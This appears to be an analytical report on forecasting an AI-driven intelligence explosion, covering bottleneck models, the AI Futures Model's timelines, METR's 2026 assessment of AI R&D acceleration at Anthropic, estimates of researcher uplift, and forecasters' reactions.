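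The compute data are too weak to distinguish between the models. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. A different but constant ratio would not change σ, but a ratio that changed over time could make both estimates wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development compute and final training runs used 10%.

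In the middle case, σ = 1, extra labour always helps but with a reduced effect. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill consider this case in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), giving compute two-thirds of the weight. Doubling labour then raises research effort by only 26% (2^(1/3) is 1.26). This weighting cuts the effective return by about two-thirds, to below 1. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to find out how much compute matters. Until someone does this, the best indirect evidence may come from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that inputs elsewhere in the economy often can't easily replace one another. That is a reason to take the ceiling seriously, but running experiments on a computer is not much like manufacturing.

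### The last tasks

Human labour can create the same kind of limit. Suppose research consists of many tasks that must be done in fixed proportions, and AI can do half of them at almost no cost. The human researchers can then move to the other half and do those tasks twice as fast. Total research doubles, but making the AI a thousand times cheaper would not increase it further, because the people are already working as fast as they can.

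*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a general formula for this limit. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited compute, research capacity can't exceed

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is human labour, and σ measures how easily progress on one task can make up for a lack of progress on another. The value of σ must be below 1, and σ = 0 corresponds to fixed proportions.

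| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum gain, σ = 0 | Maximum gain, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 100% | no limit from human labour | no limit from human labour |

If research requires its tasks in fixed proportions, automating the first half of them can at most double its pace. Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times, and automating the last 1% removes the limit. AI could therefore do most of a laboratory's work for some time without causing an intelligence explosion. A limited supply of chips could keep the actual gains much smaller than these maximums.

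One part of the software can also limit the gains from improving another. If two processes each use half of the computation in training, improving only one of them can at most halve the total computation. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve limits it. AI may speed up work with quick, clear tests, such as making a program run faster, long before it can speed up the design of new kinds of model. It might also become very good at AI research without becoming much better at the messier work that most of the economy depends on.

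#### A million researchers at once

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that the usual formula for research progress lets it become arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work at the same time. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, build them and test them in sequence. AI research also includes long computations whose steps must run in order, and a million AI researchers would need a way to avoid all having the same idea.

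Better tools can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If the tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result still holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower, and if they improve too slowly, automation raises the growth rate only once. In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion but no longer sufficient. AI agents may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, since they can share code and records instantly. Trammell suggests measuring this by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time.

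### Deduction and measurement

Some conclusions follow from the mathematics regardless of the data. Fully automated research still slows down if r is below 1, so Good was wrong that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. If an indispensable input stays fixed, acceleration eventually stops unless ideas get easier to find. Even partial automation can sustain acceleration for a while if each gain in capability adds enough research effort.

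The mathematics can't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano, because it doesn't determine how quickly AI will master the last research tasks. If AI takes over tasks gradually and labour can replace experiments, the equations give a smooth acceleration with years of warning, much as Christiano expected. If a few tasks still done by humans limit the pace of research and AI masters them all at once, research could speed up very suddenly, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view. The bottlenecks that sceptics cite as reasons to expect a slow start can therefore make the later change more abrupt. Even so, a tenfold gain from automating 90% of the tasks would be an obvious warning.

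In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden tried to express this uncertainty as probabilities. Davidson and Daniel Eth had argued earlier that fully automating AI research could set off an explosion driven by software alone. The later model adds an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, diminishing returns to working in parallel, and a limit on how efficient software can become. It gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. These figures are based on judgement more than measurement, because they depend on the ranges that Davidson and Houlden considered plausible for each input.

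### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, makes its forecasts with a model that combines many of these parts. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, in large part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding.

The model first estimates when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. AI Futures Project considers a permanent human advantage at coding unrealistic, so it set the top of the curve above 100%. The model therefore assumes that AI will eventually master every coding task and overcome the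 last-task bottleneck.

The next stage concerns research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the human researchers whose taste is worse than its own. Total research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments the company can run. Software then improves according to Jones's formula, where b is how quickly research gets harder. In this model, good taste can make up for scarce chips because the company learns more from each experiment.

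Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made two main changes to their model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). The model now assumes that a company must train a new AI system before it can benefit from better software, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. They also added two ways of estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The original method relied on METR's time horizon, and the new ones use AI companies' revenue and their engineers' coding uplift.

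They prefer uplift, and offer a simple version of that method in which uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, those doublings take about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. In the table, one input changes at a time.

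| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months from August 2026 | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

The last two values come from METR's follow-up trial with programmers, which probably underestimated the benefit of AI. The doubling-time estimate relies heavily on surveys in which Anthropic's staff judged their own uplift. Lifland and colleagues argue that a bias in such answers affects the trend less if it stays constant, but the bias may have grown as the tools became more impressive.

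The time-horizon method has worse problems, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The forecast also depends on how quickly the horizon's doubling time shrinks. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing this assumption alone in the earlier version of the model could move the predicted date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

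All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be, because all three feed into the same model of how effective compute grows, and the same people chose the inputs. The agreement also covers only when coding will be automated. Later progress depends on research taste, which is even harder to measure than coding speed.

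The three forecasters still disagreed widely in August about when an Automated Coder would arrive:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates apply if companies go as fast as is technically feasible, without delays from regulation or deliberate caution. In November the AI Futures Project announced in the title of another update that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen in 2027 after all.

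## Data from inside AI companies

Any forecast of when AI will automate its own development needs an estimate of how much AI speeds up research today. Outsiders have mostly had to guess this from public benchmarks and small surveys. AI companies know more, because they can see the scores of models they haven't released and how their researchers spend their time. In the autumn of 2026 several companies published some of this information, and Anthropic let METR inspect a much larger collection.

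### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They saw benchmark scores for internal models, records of algorithmic improvements, figures on training compute and headcount, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much AI helped each team. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

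The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends on which models METR counted and how it analysed them.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's, published with its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
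| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| METR's, under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR's main estimate is higher than Anthropic's because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these unreleased models finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, without a lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change therefore depends heavily on a few models that outsiders can't test.

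The speed-up drops from 1.9 to 1.4 because it depends on which earlier pace is used for comparison. For example, if Anthropic's best score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the year after, its own pace increased 1.9-fold. But if the best score from any company had been rising by 13.5 points a year, 19 points is only 1.4 times the industry's earlier pace. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Todd had suggested in the spring that the company was catching up. A company that is behind can use methods that others have already found to work, so its progress is weaker evidence that researchers are discovering new methods faster.

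METR weighed all this with evidence it could not publish and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, on which models tend to do best. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's staff did not all agree.

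#### The cause, and the missing evidence

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and the contributions simply add up, AI adds 80% of the old pace and everything else adds 20%, so without AI, Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before.

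Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, but according to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no clear limit on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. The absence of a bottleneck so far is also only weak evidence against a later one, because even in models where a shortage of chips eventually slows research, progress can speed up a little at first.

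The public can't check most of these judgements. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish defended this, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That is a reasonable concern, but without that evidence, readers have to take the 80% almost entirely on trust. The public version gives more support for the 1.9.

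METR has some independence from Anthropic. It takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. It has also criticised Anthropic on this subject. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). METR read both the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

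In early November Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. The company meets the threshold when capability is growing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The threshold would be lower if the policy used the average earlier rate instead of the fastest.

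### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses three steps to estimate how much more.

Growth in training compute has not sped up, so software must supply all the extra growth in effective compute. If software normally provides a share s of progress, it must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. That factor is 3 if s is a half and 2.5 if s is two-thirds. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, and widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

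Software progress in turn requires both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that research effort is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experiment compute. If experiment compute grows no faster than usual, a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore implies a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. Companies used to compensate by hiring more people, but they aren't hiring fast enough for the new pace. The uplift from AI therefore has to keep growing to stop progress from slowing down again. Cotra thinks that after several months the necessary uplift may be about 10, but that a much larger or smaller number is plausible.

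The table shows how much the second step depends on its assumptions. It gives the labour uplift needed to double progress before ideas get any harder to find. The weight is the exponent on labour, and one minus the weight is the exponent on experiment compute.

| Software's share of normal progress | Software must improve | Labour weight 0.55 | Labour weight 0.5 | Labour weight 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
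| 50% | 3.0 times as fast | 7.4 | 9.0 | 27 |
| 58% | 2.7 times as fast | 6.2 | 7.4 | 20 |
| 77% | 2.3 times as fast | 4.5 | 5.3 | 12 |

If Jared Kaplan of Anthropic is right that most recent progress has come from algorithms, the bottom row is the most realistic, and the uplift may be smaller than Cotra's. If experiments matter much more than labour, the uplift may be considerably larger.

The third step is even more sensitive. Suppose software efficiency normally triples every year, and each doubling of efficiency makes the next improvement twice as hard. Software that improves 2.5 times as fast as usual then needs a labour uplift of about 6 at the start, 11 after two months, 19 after four months, and roughly 170 after a year. Nobody claims an uplift that large. Either ideas get harder to find more slowly than assumed here, or something other than AI labour supplied much of the past year's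 acceleration. METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025 fits the second explanation.

Other researchers have put the necessary uplift lower. Kwa (2026), in a July note on METR's website, guessed that an uplift of about 3.5 would be enough to double the pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* put it at around 5. All of these estimates use a demanding definition of uplift. A tenfold uplift is equivalent to giving every researcher ten working days for each calendar day, including time to think, read and talk to colleagues, which would achieve more than hiring ten times as many people.

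### What staff say about their own productivity

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, which is almost exactly the uplift that Cotra calculated. Staff had reported about half that for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Cotra notes that 12 is surprisingly close to 10. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't translate directly into a faster company. The match shouldn't add much confidence in either figure, since Cotra's could easily have been 5 or 20.

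Staff may also have interpreted the question differently. If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, the researcher's whole job goes only about 1.6 times as fast (1/(0.6 + 0.4/12) ≈ 1.58). Either 12 or 1.6 could be an honest answer, depending on whether the researcher was thinking about coding or all of their work.

METR had raised similar problems before. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a staff survey, and in May METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk. Its objections included the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. In a larger survey published the same month, METR (2026) asked people separately about speed and value, and concluded that reported gains in speed probably overstate gains in value. For example, a researcher who now makes twelve charts in the time one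 used to take is working twelve times as fast, but the eleven extra charts may not be worth much.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. *When AI builds itself* says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa nevertheless argued that the increase implies a researcher uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, under standard economic assumptions and provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. As an illustration, if coding has a weight of one-third in a formula for research output, eight times as much code doubles the output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. With a weight of one-half, the uplift is 2.8. Kwa's condition about the code is a strong assumption, since AI often writes longer code than people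 do, and colleagues at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

An uplift somewhere above 2 is therefore easier to defend than one of 10 or 12. Whether 2 is enough depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused.

### How much credit AI deserves

The economist Karthik Tadepalli objected that METR's 80% figure overstates AI's share of the acceleration, because research depends on experiment compute as well as labour. With exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, AI's share falls from 80% to 0.55 × 80%, or 44%.

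That multiplication is right if growth in experiment compute sped up as much as growth in labour did. If it sped up half as much, AI's share would be 57%, and if it didn't speed up at all, the share would stay at 80%. METR's confident statement about compute doesn't settle this, because it is about training compute. A company can keep training compute growing at the usual rate while using much more compute for experiments. METR saw relevant internal figures, but the published version doesn't resolve the question.

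The answer strongly affects Cotra's calculation. This table is based on three assumptions: progress has doubled, software normally provides half of progress, and labour and experiments have equal weight. It again leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

| AI's share of the acceleration | Pace without AI | Labour uplift AI must have provided |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 4.6 |
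| 57% | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 44% | 1.6 | 2.0 |

If Tadepalli is right, an uplift of about 2 would be enough to explain AI's part in the doubling, so researchers need not be working ten times as fast. The faster progress would still be real, but it would be less likely to lead to further acceleration, because over half of it would come from spending that can't keep accelerating for long.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano reached a similar view by looking at what companies put into research. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, they found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, which leaves open how much of the gain came from AI. The effects of spending and AI are hard to separate even in principle. A company may buy more chips because AI agents can now run more experiments, which would make some of the growth in compute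 an effect of AI.

McCandlish promised in November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. The company's most relevant publication since then is Kaplan's 4 December post on the role of algorithms. The post is evidence that research, rather than larger training runs, produced the acceleration, but it doesn't show whether the research went faster because of AI, more experiments or more staff.

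### Claude's share of the work

On 17 September, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic examined Slack messages and other records of its work, then rated each kind of work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with nobody involved. Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it can do most of a task from a brief request while a person supervises.

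In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or collaborated closely with people, but it reached AL5 in none of it. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of later models, but it doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did its 26% without taking any human time, and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with much of the rest, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time and the tasks it leads may be less important. Anthropic's own models did the rating, which is another reason for caution.

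Two measurements also can't show when Claude will lead all of the work. If February's share is taken as 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 50% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve through the same points reaches 50% in October 2026 and 90% early in 2027. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. That forecast falls between the two curves. None of these three projections accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are much harder.

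### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not Anthropic, have published data on how often AI succeeds at real research tasks of different lengths. OpenAI released monthly data in September and a longer, more detailed series in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released its Gemini Argon model.

Naam calculates from this data that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is generous, because Naam raised the success rate to allow for failures the model didn't cause, such as when researchers gave an agent an ambiguous or impossible task, or when its tools broke.

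These task lengths are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. People often convert capability scores into time horizons using the rule that a gain of about five points on the Epoch index doubles the 80% horizon. Naam finds that this method gives a horizon 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario had AI doing tasks more than 100 times longer than those it actually does.

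Some of the gap arises because METR times skilled professionals who are new to the problem, whereas a company's researchers know their own code and may do the same job up to ten times faster. A task that METR would count as five hours could take the right researcher half an hour. Allowing for the full factor of ten shrinks Naam's gaps to about 3 and 4, but ten is the top of the estimated range, so the remaining gaps are probably larger. Naam accepts that METR and the *AI 2027* forecasters knew about this difference.

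Closing this 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or about 15 months if the horizon doubled every three months. But OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October.

Short horizons don't contradict METR's finding of faster progress, because Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from people working with AI, who can gain time even from agents that often fail. But such horizons are harder to reconcile with a tenfold uplift. OpenAI's October success rates were 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If checking took no time and researchers did every failed task themselves, their uplift would be 1/(1 − 0.46), or 1.9, on the shorter tasks and 1.5 on the longer ones. A tenfold uplift would require a success rate of at least 90%.

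This simple rule leaves out several advantages of agents. A researcher can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again, run many agents at once, or try ideas that nobody would have had time for. Anthropic's newest internal models may also be better than the ones OpenAI was using. Still, success rates like OpenAI's fit an uplift of 2 or 3 better than one of 10. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing the same kind of data, and Naam criticises the company for asking the public to accept such an important claim without it.

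### How forecasters reacted

Cotra called METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. Cotra wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That same month, the AI Futures Project judged that an intelligence explosion in 2027 looked likely after all. These reactions aren't independent, since Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project commented on Cotra's article before it appeared.

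Future progress depends heavily on whether the acceleration compounds. The next table starts at twice the old rate in October 2026 and shows how much progress would follow, measured in years at that old rate.

| What happens to the pace | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 2 | 2 years | 4 years |
| It doubles every year | 2.9 years | 8.7 years |
| It doubles every six months | 4.3 years | 22 years |

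METR's data can't yet distinguish between these. A pace that jumped to 2 during 2026 and stayed there would have produced much the same scores so far as one still climbing. A one-off doubling would bring forward everyone's dates without changing the shape of the curve, while the other two rows would mean that Anthropic is at or near a feedback threshold. METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because some growth rates rose further shortly before the assessment ended.

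Several people who follow the subject closely had expected much less. METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. What happened is closer to Paul Christiano's 2018 prediction of a visible speed-up before AI became superb at research. Christiano did not assume this warning would leave much time to respond.

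Others hardly changed their minds, for opposite reasons. Mowshowitz made only small updates because he had already concluded that progress was accelerating. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5 in its technical documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and people with inside information had been warning that their information pointed to short timelines. Mowshowitz found it odd that people had discounted those warnings until METR confirmed them.

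Naam remained unconvinced that superintelligence was close, because the assessment measured progress with an index of well-specified tasks, and data from OpenAI and Google showed that AI does much worse on ordinary research. Someone with this view can accept that Anthropic's scores are rising twice as fast and still expect the remaining work to take many years. OpenAI's researchers supplied much of Naam's evidence, but the company aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress.
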